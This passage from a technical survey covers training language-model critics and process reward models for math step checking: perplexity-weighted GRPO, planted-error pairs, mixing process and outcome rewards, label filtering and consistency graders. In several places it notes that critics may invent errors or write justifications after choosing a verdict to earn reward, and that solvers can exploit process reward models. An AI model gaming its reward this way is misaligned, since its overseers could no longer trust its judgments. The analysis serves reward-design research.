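| Qwen2 | 34.6 | 2.5 | 66.0 |
| LLaMA | 17.8 | −30.5 | 16.8 |
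| Mistral | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

Qwen2 was clearly lenient toward its own solutions, but the evidence that LLaMA and Mistral favored theirs is weak. LLaMA treated its own solutions and Qwen2's almost identically, and Mistral accepted nearly everything.

Perplexity fits the results better than authorship does. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so text with a perplexity of 2 is about as hard to predict as a coin toss at every token. Tian and colleagues sorted the solutions into ten equal bins by their perplexity to each critic. The balance indicator fell as perplexity rose, and this trend was statistically significant for all three critics. Predictable solutions may also be clearer or contain fewer errors that the labels miss, so this does not prove that low perplexity itself makes critics lenient.

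### Weighting critiques by perplexity

The training set already contained equal numbers of solutions from each solver, half of them right and half wrong, so the identity of the solver could not predict the label. To counter the preference for predictable text, Tian and colleagues also changed GRPO's advantages. They sort the critiques in a batch by the solution's true label and the critic's verdict, then compute the mean perplexity m of the solutions in each of the four categories. A critique of a solution with perplexity x gets this weight:

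- x / m if the verdict is "correct";
- m / x if the verdict is "incorrect".

The weight multiplies the critique's advantage. If each category contains equal numbers of critiques of solutions with perplexities 2 and 4, m is 3 and the weights are:

| Perplexity | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

The weights are meant to encourage verdicts that go against the critic's preference, which means rejecting predictable solutions and accepting unpredictable ones. They do this when the verdict is correct. For example, a critic that rejects a predictable but flawed solution gets 1.5 times the usual positive advantage.

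Wrong verdicts have negative advantages, and for these the weights work against the method's aim. Accepting a predictable flawed solution is the mistake the method should correct, but the weight cuts its penalty by a third. Rejecting a predictable sound solution goes against the critic's preference, and the weight increases its penalty by half.

To illustrate the combined effect, suppose that four critiques in a group of five, the size Tian and colleagues used, accept a solution with perplexity 2 and one rejects it. For simplicity, the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This example leaves out the location score that Tian and colleagues add and the division by the standard deviation.

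| Solution | Advantages | Each of the four acceptances | The one rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | plain | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| Flawed | weighted | −0.13 | +1.20 |
| Sound | plain | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Sound | weighted | +0.13 | −1.20 |

If a single parameter controls how likely the critic is to accept this solution, and it accepts a share a of the time, the weights multiply the average update by

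0.67(1 − a) + 1.5a.

At a = 0.8, the weights strengthen the push to reject the flawed solution and the push to accept the sound one by the same factor, 1.33, so they don't steer the critic away from predictable text as such. They make updates larger where the critic's verdicts lean heavily in the preferred direction, and smaller once it accepts predictable solutions less than 40% of the time.

To oppose the preference directly, a trainer could invert the weights for wrong verdicts. At perplexity 2, this would multiply the update by 1.5 for flawed solutions and by 0.67 for sound ones. Tian and colleagues didn't test this variant or discuss how their weights affect negative advantages.

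Their method also averages the loss separately over sound and flawed solutions, ignoring critiques with zero loss, and weights the two averages equally. Their graded reward gives different scores to rejections that name different steps, so a flawed solution can produce a learning signal even when every critique rejects it, while a sound solution that every critique accepts usually produces none. Without separate averages, flawed solutions would gradually dominate the updates, even on a balanced training set.

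### What the weighting achieved

The next table compares plain GRPO with the full method. Average imbalance is the mean absolute value of the balance indicator over the three solvers. The solver gap is the highest indicator minus the lowest, which shows more directly whether the critic treats the three styles differently.

| Starting model | Accuracy (%) | Average imbalance | Solver gap | ProcessBench F1 |
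|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74.8 → 79.8 | 35.2 → 17.1 | 28.9 → 18.4 | 38.0 → 42.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 75.6 → 77.9 | 36.6 → 16.8 | 10.5 → 20.3 | 38.9 → 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4 → 68.8 | 32.7 → 24.7 | 12.1 → 14.0 | 27.1 → 28.5 |

Accuracy, F1 and imbalance improved for all three models, though Mistral's accuracy and F1 rose only slightly. The solver gap shrank only for Qwen2 and nearly doubled for LLaMA. The method seems to have been more reliable at correcting a general tendency to reject solutions than at removing the influence of style. Plain GRPO had made all three models too strict, and the weighted version was less strict. With weighting, the Qwen2 critic rejected 27.6% of LLaMA's sound solutions, down from 39.1%, but accepted 14.3% of the flawed ones, up from 7.9%.

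Some of the F1 gain does not require perplexity. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation or response length, reached 40.2, 40.4 and 28.1. The full method beat it by about two points for Qwen2 and LLaMA and by less than half a point for Mistral. For every method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the two test benchmarks, which inflates the scores and makes such small differences hard to interpret.

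Ablations on Qwen2 suggest that the perplexity weights account for most of the accuracy gain. Without the separate averages, accuracy was 78.5% and the imbalance was 24.1. Without the perplexity weights, the imbalance fell noticeably, but accuracy dropped well below that of the full method. The ablations lack a useful control that gives extra weight to whichever verdict is rare in a group, regardless of perplexity. If the perplexity weights work mainly by enlarging updates on lopsided groups, this control should do about as well.

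A critic's verdicts can become more balanced without its step checking improving. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 on GPT-4o's step-by-step annotations, the imbalance fell from 34.4 to 17.8, almost as low as with perplexity weighting, but the model's ProcessBench F1 also fell, from 26.6 to 24.6.

### Pairing sound solutions with corrupted ones

Weighting can only adjust the solutions a trainer already has. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, instead construct pairs that match until a planted error. They trained a process reward model, not a critic, and they used symbolic logic instead of mathematics. The procedure has five steps:

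1. Build a chain of deductions from rule templates and check each step with a symbolic prover.
2. Choose a step and plant an error that fits its rule. If exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true, but the corrupted step concludes that it is false.
3. Recompute all later steps from the corrupted conclusion, so that the rest of the argument stays coherent.
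4. Check that the corrupted step really is invalid. For most error types, the prover tests whether the conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, and the team discards the example if it does.
5. Translate both chains into ordinary language with the same names and background story.

For the cosine problem, this would give two solutions that share steps 0 and 1. In step 2, the correct solution uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ) and gets 152, while the corrupted one uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28. Their topic and style would be nearly identical, and the first wrong step would be known without annotation. A critic could still compare the answers, unless the corrupted solution also reached 152. Some planted errors do leave the answer unchanged. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, the corrupted chain uses a fact before establishing it and still reaches the right conclusion.

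Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 logic examples raised its average ProcessBench F1 from 4.1 to 10.0, and 20,000 examples raised it to 19.2. This transfer from logic to mathematics is encouraging, but 19.2 is a low score, and a model that starts at 4.1 may gain a good deal just by learning the task format. Chi and Wang did not train on the same number of unpaired examples, so the benefit of pairing is unknown.

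### Using later steps as wrong continuations

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) matches examples at the level of single steps. Its method, PRISM, trains a process reward model, not a critic. PRISM addresses an imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A model that learns from each step separately can do well on such data by giving most steps a high score.

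PRISM trains on pairs of possible next steps after the same prefix, one valid and one invalid, with the loss

−log σ(score of the valid step − score of the invalid step),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Only the difference matters, so high scores for everything earn nothing. The human labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team took steps from later in the same solution and labeled them as invalid continuations of the current prefix, which brought the total to about 220,000. After steps 0 and 1 of a sound cosine solution, for example, "therefore n = 152" would be an invalid next step because it comes too early. It has the same author and topic as the valid next step, so neither can serve as a cue.

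The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on these pairs and tested it on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level judgments:

| Version | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| 12,000 pairs, no later steps | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| 132,000 examples with later steps, each step scored separately | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| Full PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 |

The third row suggests that the extra data helps little unless the model compares the two steps. But PRISM mostly made the model stricter. On ProcessBench, the share of errors the model located rose by 2 to 6 points, while the share of sound solutions it accepted fell by 3 to 13 points. F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, barely changed on MATH, and fell by 1 to 2 points on the two Olympiad-level sets.

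Agrawal and colleagues defend the trade-off with a result about picking one of many candidate solutions. If a share p of the candidates is right, and the model accepts all of these and a share f of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)f), however many candidates there are. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the limit is 68%. If the model accepts no wrong solutions, rejecting right ones only means that it needs more candidates. But real models make both mistakes, and then false rejections lower the limit too. If the model in this example also rejects 30% of the right solutions, the limit drops to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 60%.

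Later steps are also questionable negative examples for a math critic. Stating a true result early may leave a gap in the explanation, but it isn't necessarily an error, and a critic trained on them might reject concise solutions. PRISM also discards pairs in which the model already scores the invalid step higher, because they are hard to learn from, even though some of them are the clearest cases of the bias PRISM is meant to correct.

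### New cues and lost information

Planted errors can introduce surface cues of their own. Agrawal and colleagues avoided artificial edits partly because they can leave superficial traces for a model to exploit. In Chi and Wang's example of a missing fact, the corrupted chain has six steps and its sound counterpart has seven. If most corrupted solutions were shorter, a critic could learn to count steps. A trainer can look for such traces by training a small classifier to tell altered steps from their sound counterparts, without access to the problem or the earlier steps. If the classifier often succeeds, the altered steps probably contain a cue, although some false statements are recognizable without context.

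Planted errors also cover a narrow range. Chi and Wang's training set is made up of eleven error types, and confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of" account for 54% of it. Another 5.9% are redundant steps, which are usually harmless in a mathematical solution. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many errors that language models make in open-ended reasoning. A critic trained on planted errors therefore needs to be tested on natural errors, which ProcessBench provides.

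Balancing can also remove useful information. A good critic may assign low probability to a false formula, in which case high perplexity is partly a sign of the error. The loss is probably greatest in short solutions, where one odd step noticeably changes the average perplexity. In long solutions, averaging over thousands of tokens can hide the effect of that step, a problem that *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) discusses.

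A cue's influence may also change during training, so example weights fixed in advance can do harm. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, studied this in a scoring model trained on human preferences between responses, not in a critic or a process reward model. They rewrote the preferred response in each pair to neutralize surface features such as formatting and tone, measured how much the model's preference changed, and gave less weight to pairs where it changed a lot. Without reweighting, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. Computing the weights once before training lowered the score to 66.4%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. Liu and colleagues caution that some rewrites may remove useful content. This is a particular risk in mathematics, where a small change in notation can make a step invalid.

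Training on equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions has a drawback if the critic later works on a different mix. Suppose it judges 90% of each class correctly. On balanced data, nine out of ten of its rejections are justified, but if only 10% of the solutions it later sees are flawed, only half are. The trainer can keep the balanced training set and require several critiques to agree before rejecting a solution, as suggested earlier for chunks. How many must agree depends on the share of flawed solutions in actual use, so the trainer should choose the number using a sample with that mix.

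## Mixing process labels with outcome labels

Even on balanced data, an outcome label doesn't show which step is wrong. Process labels do, but human-written ones are scarce and model-written ones are noisy. Someone training a critic will usually have many outcome labels but few process labels, and will want to use both.

Adding process labels does not always help. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B Instruct as a scoring model on Monte Carlo labels cleaned by a method called SCAN. It reached a ProcessBench F1 of 61.7, slightly below the 63.8 the same model scored before this training, when asked for critiques. *FreePRM* (2025) trained a scoring model without true step labels and reached 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels.

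The reason to combine outcome labels with Monte Carlo process labels is that they tend to be wrong on different solutions. Outcome labels tend to be wrong when a solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, while Monte Carlo labels are wrong mostly on hard problems. A trainer can add or multiply the two rewards, train on the labels in stages, or keep only the examples on which the two labels agree.

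### Adding the two rewards

Let o be the outcome reward, and let the process reward p be the exact-match reward for locating the first wrong step. With a weight w on the process reward, the total is

r = w × p + (1 − w) × o.

With equal weights on the process and outcome labels, critiques A (the real error), B (an invented error) and C (no error) of the cosine solution that ends in 28 earn 1, 0.5 and 0, so A now scores higher than B. In a group with one critique of each kind, their advantages are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, so training stops reinforcing B's false complaint but doesn't discourage it. B's advantage is (1 − 2w)/3, where w is the process label's weight, so it turns negative once w exceeds 0.5.

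The other case is the solution from the previous section that reaches 152 through a false claim about distances from multiples of 180°. Critique D flags the claim and gives the verdict "incorrect", while critique E flags no errors and gives the verdict "correct".

| Final answer | Critique | o | p | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A: rejects, real error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
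| 28 | B: rejects, invented error | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 28 | C: passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 152 | D: rejects, real error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 152 | E: passes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With equal weights, D and E get the same reward, so a group of only D and E provides no training signal. If the process reward's weight is below 0.5, training reinforces E. A trainer who wants the critic to report flaws behind right answers therefore has to give the process reward more than half of the weight. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, weights of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect in a group of only D and E. The exact weight still matters in groups with a wider mix of critiques. In a group with one each of A, B and C, B's advantage before that division is −0.07 at a weight of 0.6 and −0.27 at 0.9.

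A weight above 0.5 also makes the critic follow the process label when that label is wrong. How often this happens depends on the problems. Suppose a labeling model flags 80% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones. Given how often the ProcessBench experts found invalid steps in solutions with right answers, the model's flags on such solutions would be correct 22% of the time on GSM8K, 65% on MATH and 90% on Omni-MATH. The same weight would teach the critic to make mostly false complaints on grade-school problems and mostly valid ones on Olympiad problems. Because GRPO compares only critiques of the same solution, the trainer can use a different weight for each problem set, after reading a few dozen solutions from each where the two labels disagree.

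In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested several mixing weights, but on a solver rather than a critic. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the reference calculations. They also checked whether the model's reasoning was valid on 45 questions.

| Weight on the process reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
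|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | not reported |
| 0 | 53.8 | 40 |

The model with a weight of 0.1 did 4 points worse than the one with no process reward. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but it could also be chance variation between training runs. The process reward alone gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning, because the model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. A critic that earns reward for every step it labels might pad its critiques in a similar way. The reward p above is less prone to this because it depends on a single position.

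### Multiplying the rewards

Under a product, r = p × o, the critic earns a reward only if both the verdict and the location match their labels. For the solution that ends in 28, this is the same as the exact-match reward. For the one that ends in 152, every critique gets 0 because D fails on the outcome label and E fails on the process label, so GRPO gives the critic no training signal. The product in effect removes from training the solutions that best distinguish checking the steps from comparing answers.

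Solvers don't have this problem, because a solver can write a different solution. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded solvers only if the answer was right and a verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the derivation sound. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 37.1 to 41.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 43.2 to 47.1 for Qwen3-14B-Base. However, the larger model's score on one of the seven, SuperGPQA, fell from 41.3 to 31.6. These results don't show how to train critics, because a critic has to judge whatever solution it gets.

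The product can work for a critic that judges the answer and the steps separately, as in the output format of TIPS. A critic that flags the false claim but accepts the answer 152 then matches both labels and earns the full reward under a sum or a product. The trainer can also redefine the verdict so that "correct" means a right answer with no invalid step. The two labels then cannot conflict, but the trainer needs process labels for every solution with a right answer.

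A gate can also control when the process reward applies. *VeriGate* (2026) treats outcome rewards as reliable but sparse, and process reward models as more detailed but potentially biased or exploitable. It therefore uses process scores only for problems on which every sampled solution gets an outcome reward of zero. A trainer could adapt this to critics by using p only when all critiques of a solution give the same verdict. In a group of only critiques like A and B, where the outcome reward provides no signal, A would then get a higher reward than B. But if the group also included a critique like C, A and B would tie again.

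This kind of gate does not protect against poor process scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such a gate to train solvers. GRPO without process scores averaged 63.0% accuracy on six benchmarks. Adding scores from the paper's own process reward model raised this to 65.4%, but adding scores from a model trained only on a small set of human labels lowered it to 59.0%, slightly below the untrained solver's 59.2%.

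### How verifiers judge right answers with flawed derivations

Solutions like the one that ends in 152 are common. Wang and colleagues collected answers to 2,500 science and mathematics questions from a range of models, and human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. In one example, the solver finds a circle's area using the formula for its circumference, 2πr. The answer is still correct because the radius is 2, so both formulas give 4π.

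The PRIME benchmark has 2,530 solutions to college-level problems. Eighteen experts gave each solution two labels, one for the final answer and one for the whole solution, which counts as correct only if the derivation is also sound. The verifiers see the reference answer.

| Verifier | Accuracy on the final answer (%) | Accuracy on the whole solution (%) | Accuracy on right answers with flawed derivations (%) |
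|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| xVerify-9B-C | 84.9 | 72.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 45.9 |

Accuracy on the final answer is between 85% and 90% for all six, while accuracy on the flawed derivations ranges from 5% to 46%. CompassVerifier does worst on the flawed derivations because its developers built it to compare answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B probably understate its ability, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which its verdicts had varied over eight attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result, with 91.5% on the final answer and 88.6% on the whole solution.

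To choose a weight, a trainer could train critics with several weights and test them on a set of such solutions. A critic with too little weight on the process reward should do about as well as the others on final answers but much worse on the flawed derivations.

### Varying the share of process labels

No published experiment seems to vary the share of process labels for a critic trained by reinforcement learning. *DeepCritic* compared human and Monte Carlo labels but did not mix either with outcome labels. In the closest test, Gan and colleagues trained a scoring model, starting from Qwen3-4B. They used a fifth of PRM800K for process labels and a separate dataset for outcome labels, with three outcome-labeled solutions for every process-labeled one.

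Their model gives each step two probabilities. The break probability, α, is the chance that the step makes a valid argument invalid. The repair probability, β, is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If the argument was valid with probability v before the step, the probability afterwards is

v(1 − α) + (1 − v)β.

Process labels train this value after each labeled step, and outcome labels train it after the last step. If the cosine solution that ends in 28 has α = 0.8 for step 2, α = 0.05 for the other steps and β = 0.05 throughout, the probability that the argument is valid is 0.95 after step 0, then 0.91, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.25. The outcome label "incorrect" pushes the final value down. By the paper's gradient formula, it pushes step 2's break probability up more than ten times as strongly as any other step's. If α were 0.05 for step 2 as well, the push would be almost equal for all five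 steps. The outcome label thus reinforces a difference in break probability that the model has already learned, but the model needs process labels to learn that difference in the first place.

The results fit this account:

| Training signal | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 |
| Process labels only | 58.3 |
| Both, but outcome labels do not affect earlier steps | 61.8 |
| Both | 65.8 |

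Gan and colleagues also varied the ratio of outcome-labeled to process-labeled solutions from 1:1 to 9:1. The gains over process labels alone generally grew with this ratio, but the researchers measured them on searching for solutions and training solvers, not on locating errors. They also kept the number of process labels fixed, so a higher ratio meant more training data.

Suppose a critic is trained with GRPO, and a share s of the training solutions have process labels. Critiques of those solutions earn the reward p, and critiques of the rest earn o. If every group contains one critique each like A, B and C, the average advantage of A is (1 + s)/3 and that of B is (1 − 2s)/3. In this simplified case, B's false complaint is still reinforced on average until half of the solutions have process labels, but A has a higher average advantage than B whenever s is above zero. Once critiques like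 C have disappeared during training, the outcome-labeled solutions give no signal, and only the process-labeled solutions still favor A over B. A small number of process labels may therefore be most useful late in training.

To test this, one could train copies of the same critic with process labels on 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the solutions, keeping the solutions and the number of training steps the same. Another run at 5%, with all the process labels used at the end of training, would show whether their timing matters.

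### Training in stages

EurusPRM, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, was trained in two stages. Its developers first trained it on outcome labels and derived step scores from the resulting model. They then continued training on step labels, which they got by having two larger models insert small errors into correct solutions. They also mixed some outcome-labeled solutions into this second stage.

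Published measurements of the benefit conflict:

| ProcessBench F1 reported by | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 34.5 | 46.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Fan and colleagues report that the second stage improved F1 by 11 to 13 points on each of the four problem sets. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised F1 by 3 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 2 on Omni-MATH. The difference may be due to the threshold. A process reward model gives each step a numerical score, and whoever tests the model has to choose how low a score counts as an error.

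Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions on solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 27.4%, but nearly all of the gain came from GSM8K, where the second version got one more of the seven such solutions right.

EurusPRM is therefore weak evidence for training in stages. Even the higher score of 46.6 is below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human step labels alone. EurusPRM was also not compared with a model trained on both kinds of labels from the start, so any gain might come from the step labels rather than the order of training.

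### Keeping examples on which the labels agree

When process labels are noisy, a trainer can compare labels from two sources and discard the solutions on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues had Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge every step as well. They kept a solution only if both methods put the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data.

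| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Both agree | about 40% of these | about the same as the judge alone |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Filtering clearly improved on the Monte Carlo labels but only matched the judge's. Since the judge had to label every solution, the filter saved training time but no labeling work. Zhang and colleagues got much better results with more data. They filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, and their final 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.5.

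That model also located the error in 53.9% of the solutions that had a wrong step but a right answer, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. This is surprising because Monte Carlo labels tend to miss errors that the judge catches in such solutions, so the filter should have removed most of them from the training data. The model seems to have applied what it learned from errors in wrong-answer solutions.

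The filter's main side effect is to favor easy examples. Suppose both sources find the right position 95% of the time on easy solutions and 50% of the time on hard ones, that they make mistakes independently, and that a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of four other positions. They then agree on 90% of the easy solutions and 31% of the hard ones. If half the solutions in the original set were hard, only a quarter of those in the filtered set are. One in five of the remaining hard solutions still has a wrong label, because both sources made the same mistake. To keep the original mix, the trainer can filter each difficulty level separately and take the same number from each. The discarded hard solutions are also good candidates for human labeling.

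*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) filters solutions during reinforcement learning instead. Its method, PROF, samples more solutions from a solver than it needs. It keeps the right-answer solutions with the highest process scores and either a random selection of the wrong-answer solutions or those with the lowest scores, balancing the two groups as far as possible. Applied to the critiques of the cosine solution that ends in 28, such a filter would keep A and C and drop B, so B's false complaint would not affect training. For the solution that ends in 152, it would drop both D and E, and the critic would learn as little as it does under a product.

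Ye and colleagues prefer filtering to adding the rewards because a solver can learn to exploit the mistakes of a process reward model. This is less of a risk for a critic when a rule compares the step it reports with a fixed label, because the wording of the critique can't change the label.

Their filter was also less selective than it first appears. In a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged 26.3% of the solutions with right answers to be flawed. Discarding the half with the lowest process scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, but discarding half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the solutions kept were still flawed.

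### Correcting noisy labels

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to correct doubtful labels in two stages rather than discard them. They start with hard Monte Carlo labels for 128,000 solutions, based on eight completions per step.

The first stage handles errors that the solver later corrected. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looks for successful completions that explicitly correct the step, and these then count as failures for that step. Suppose only two of eight completions from step 2 of the cosine solution reach 152, both after noticing the missing minus sign. The step's original label would be "correct", but after this stage it has no successes left, so the label becomes "incorrect".

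The second stage uses the process reward model itself to revise the labels. After training on the corrected labels, the model scores every step from 0 to 1. If a score differs from the step's label by more than a threshold, it replaces the label. Another round of training then begins. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. The following averages over the four problem sets are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

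| Training labels | Errors located (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 20.1 | 71.3 | 30.4 |
| After the judge's corrections | 35.2 | 72.5 | 44.3 |
| After relabeling as well | 47.4 | 74.3 | 57.4 |

The model located more than twice as many errors without rejecting sound solutions more often, which few of the other training changes have achieved. Its F1 is about the same as the one Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. The accuracies that Xie and colleagues report imply an F1 of about 47 for the second row. If that is right, the judge's corrections account for more of the gain than the table suggests.

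The relabeling rule is risky because it can erase correct labels. Suppose step 1 of the cosine solution is labeled 0 because all eight completions later went wrong, and the model scores it 0.75. The rule improves the label by changing it to 0.75. But if the model also scores the false formula in step 2 at 0.75, the rule makes the same change there and almost removes the label marking the error. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise remains after the first stage, so a strong disagreement more likely means the label is wrong. But in their comparison with human labels, only 67% to 69% of the judge's corrected labels matched, up from 61% to 67% before.

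To adapt the rule to a critic that writes critiques, a trainer could score each step by the share of the critic's critiques that accept it. Nobody seems to have tried this. The critic's biases would affect the labels it is trained on. If it is lenient toward predictable text, for example, relabeling would mark errors in predictable solutions as valid steps, and the next round of training would make the critic even more lenient.

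Agreement between labeling models can hide the same kind of bias. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models to write the solutions, complete them and judge the steps, then trained another Qwen model on the labels. Models from one family may well overlook the same errors, and a filter based on agreement will keep the resulting wrong labels. A judge from a different family reduces this risk. People should also check a sample of the labels that passed the filter, including some solutions that both sources called sound, because any errors that both missed would be there.

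## Rewarding critiques that support the verdict and are true

In their audit, Fan and colleagues found that a critic can name the right step but explain the error badly. Process labels can't correct this, because the reward depends only on whether the critic's step number matches the label. A trainer can instead have a second model, the grader, read and score each critique, and include that score in the reward. What the critic learns then depends on the grader's criteria.

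### Three things a grader can check

The grader can check whether the critique supports the verdict, whether the errors it reports are real, or whether its reasons match those of human experts. These checks are easy to confuse, partly because papers use "consistency" for more than one of them. The table applies all three checks to critiques of the cosine solution, in which the formula in step 2 lacks a minus sign and the solver gets 28 instead of 152. Critiques A, B and C are from the first section, and F and G are new.

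| Critique | Verdict | Supports the verdict | Reported errors are real | Matches the expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing minus sign in step 2 | incorrect | yes | yes | yes |
| B: wrong subtraction in step 1 | incorrect | yes | no | no |
| C: no errors | correct | yes | none reported | no |
| F: missing minus sign in step 2 | correct | no | yes | yes |
| G: cos 28° is positive, cos 568° is negative | incorrect | yes | yes | no |

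Critique B passes the first check because a wrong subtraction in step 1 would justify the verdict "incorrect", but it fails the second because 568 − 360 really is 208. Critique F describes the real error and then accepts the solution. Critique G gives a sound reason for rejecting the answer, but an expert who traced the mistake to step 2 would have given a different one. Critique C reports no errors, so it can't report a false one, and only the comparison with an expert shows what it overlooked.

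*Stepwise Think-Critique* trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems and judge each of its own steps, using what it calls a critique-consistency reward. The model earns this reward when its label for the last step, which contains the final answer, agrees with the answer key. Despite its name, this is an outcome reward, and it does not depend on whether the critique supports the label. Reinforcement learning with this reward, along with rewards for right answers and correct formatting, raised the share of wrong answers that the model recognized as wrong from 11.4% to 42.6%, but lowered the share of right answers it accepted from 98.8% to 89.8%. Both figures measure verdicts, so they don't show whether the critiques became more consistent with them.

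### Checking that the verdict follows from the critique

The best-known reward for consistency between reasoning and verdict was developed for a different task. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two responses to a question, usually about an image. When the model was rewarded only for choosing correctly, it sometimes wrote that response 2 was better and then chose response 1. If response 1 was the right choice, training reinforced the contradiction.

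They added a referee, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which checks whether the reasoning leads to the choice. The full reward is:

r = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

where each term is 0 or 1. For correctly formatted outputs this gives:

| Choice | Reasoning supports it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | yes | 2.0 |
| right | no | 1.5 |
| wrong | yes | 0.5 |
| wrong | no | 0.5 |

The model earns the consistency bonus only when its choice is right. Zhang and colleagues added this condition because a separate bonus could give a high reward to a wrong choice with matching reasoning, which might train the model to prioritize consistency over correctness.

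This rule can still reward a model for contradicting its own reasoning. If the reasoning favors the wrong response, following it earns 0.5 and contradicting it earns 1.5. The model earns another 0.5 if its reasoning also supports the right choice. It could achieve this by reasoning better, or by choosing first and then writing an argument for the choice. A math critic that chooses first would produce critiques like critique B, because any complaint about any step supports the verdict "incorrect". A consistency reward may therefore replace open contradictions with invented errors, which are harder to notice.

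Zhang and colleagues report that removing the consistency reward caused significant hallucination with every algorithm they tried and made it hard to get stable test results, but they give no figures for this. They do give figures for two numerical safeguards in the training algorithm. The full method scored 71.9% on VL Reward-Bench, a test of models that judge responses about images, and removing one of the safeguards lowered this to 69.0% in one case and 67.4% in the other. The size of the consistency reward's contribution is therefore unknown, and nobody has shown that it carries over from preferences about images to mathematics.

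A math critic may not need a referee to catch contradictions between its critique and its verdict. If the critic labels every step, a program can detect a verdict that contradicts the labels, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' rule does. A trainer can also remove the separate verdict and count a solution as rejected whenever the critic lists an error. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this when grading critiques of university-level proofs. The critic then can't list an error and still accept the solution, though it may reject a sound proof by listing something trivial. A referee would still be useful for catching contradictions between the list and the longer discussion before it.

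### How meta-verification works

Checking whether reported errors are real is harder, because the grader has to understand the mathematics. Shao and colleagues call this meta-verification. Their critic reads proofs and scores them 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal errors or gaps. They built the reward in five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests, had a language model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked experts to score a random sample.
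2. They trained a first critic with the reward format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|). The format term is 1 if the output contains both a critique and a score. As noted earlier, this reward left the critic free to invent errors.
3. Experts read critiques by this first critic and graded their quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. They trained a grader on these grades by reinforcement learning. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, writes an analysis of the critique and then grades it. Its reward has the same form as the critic's.
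5. They continued training the critic with the grade as a third factor:

r = format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|) × grade.

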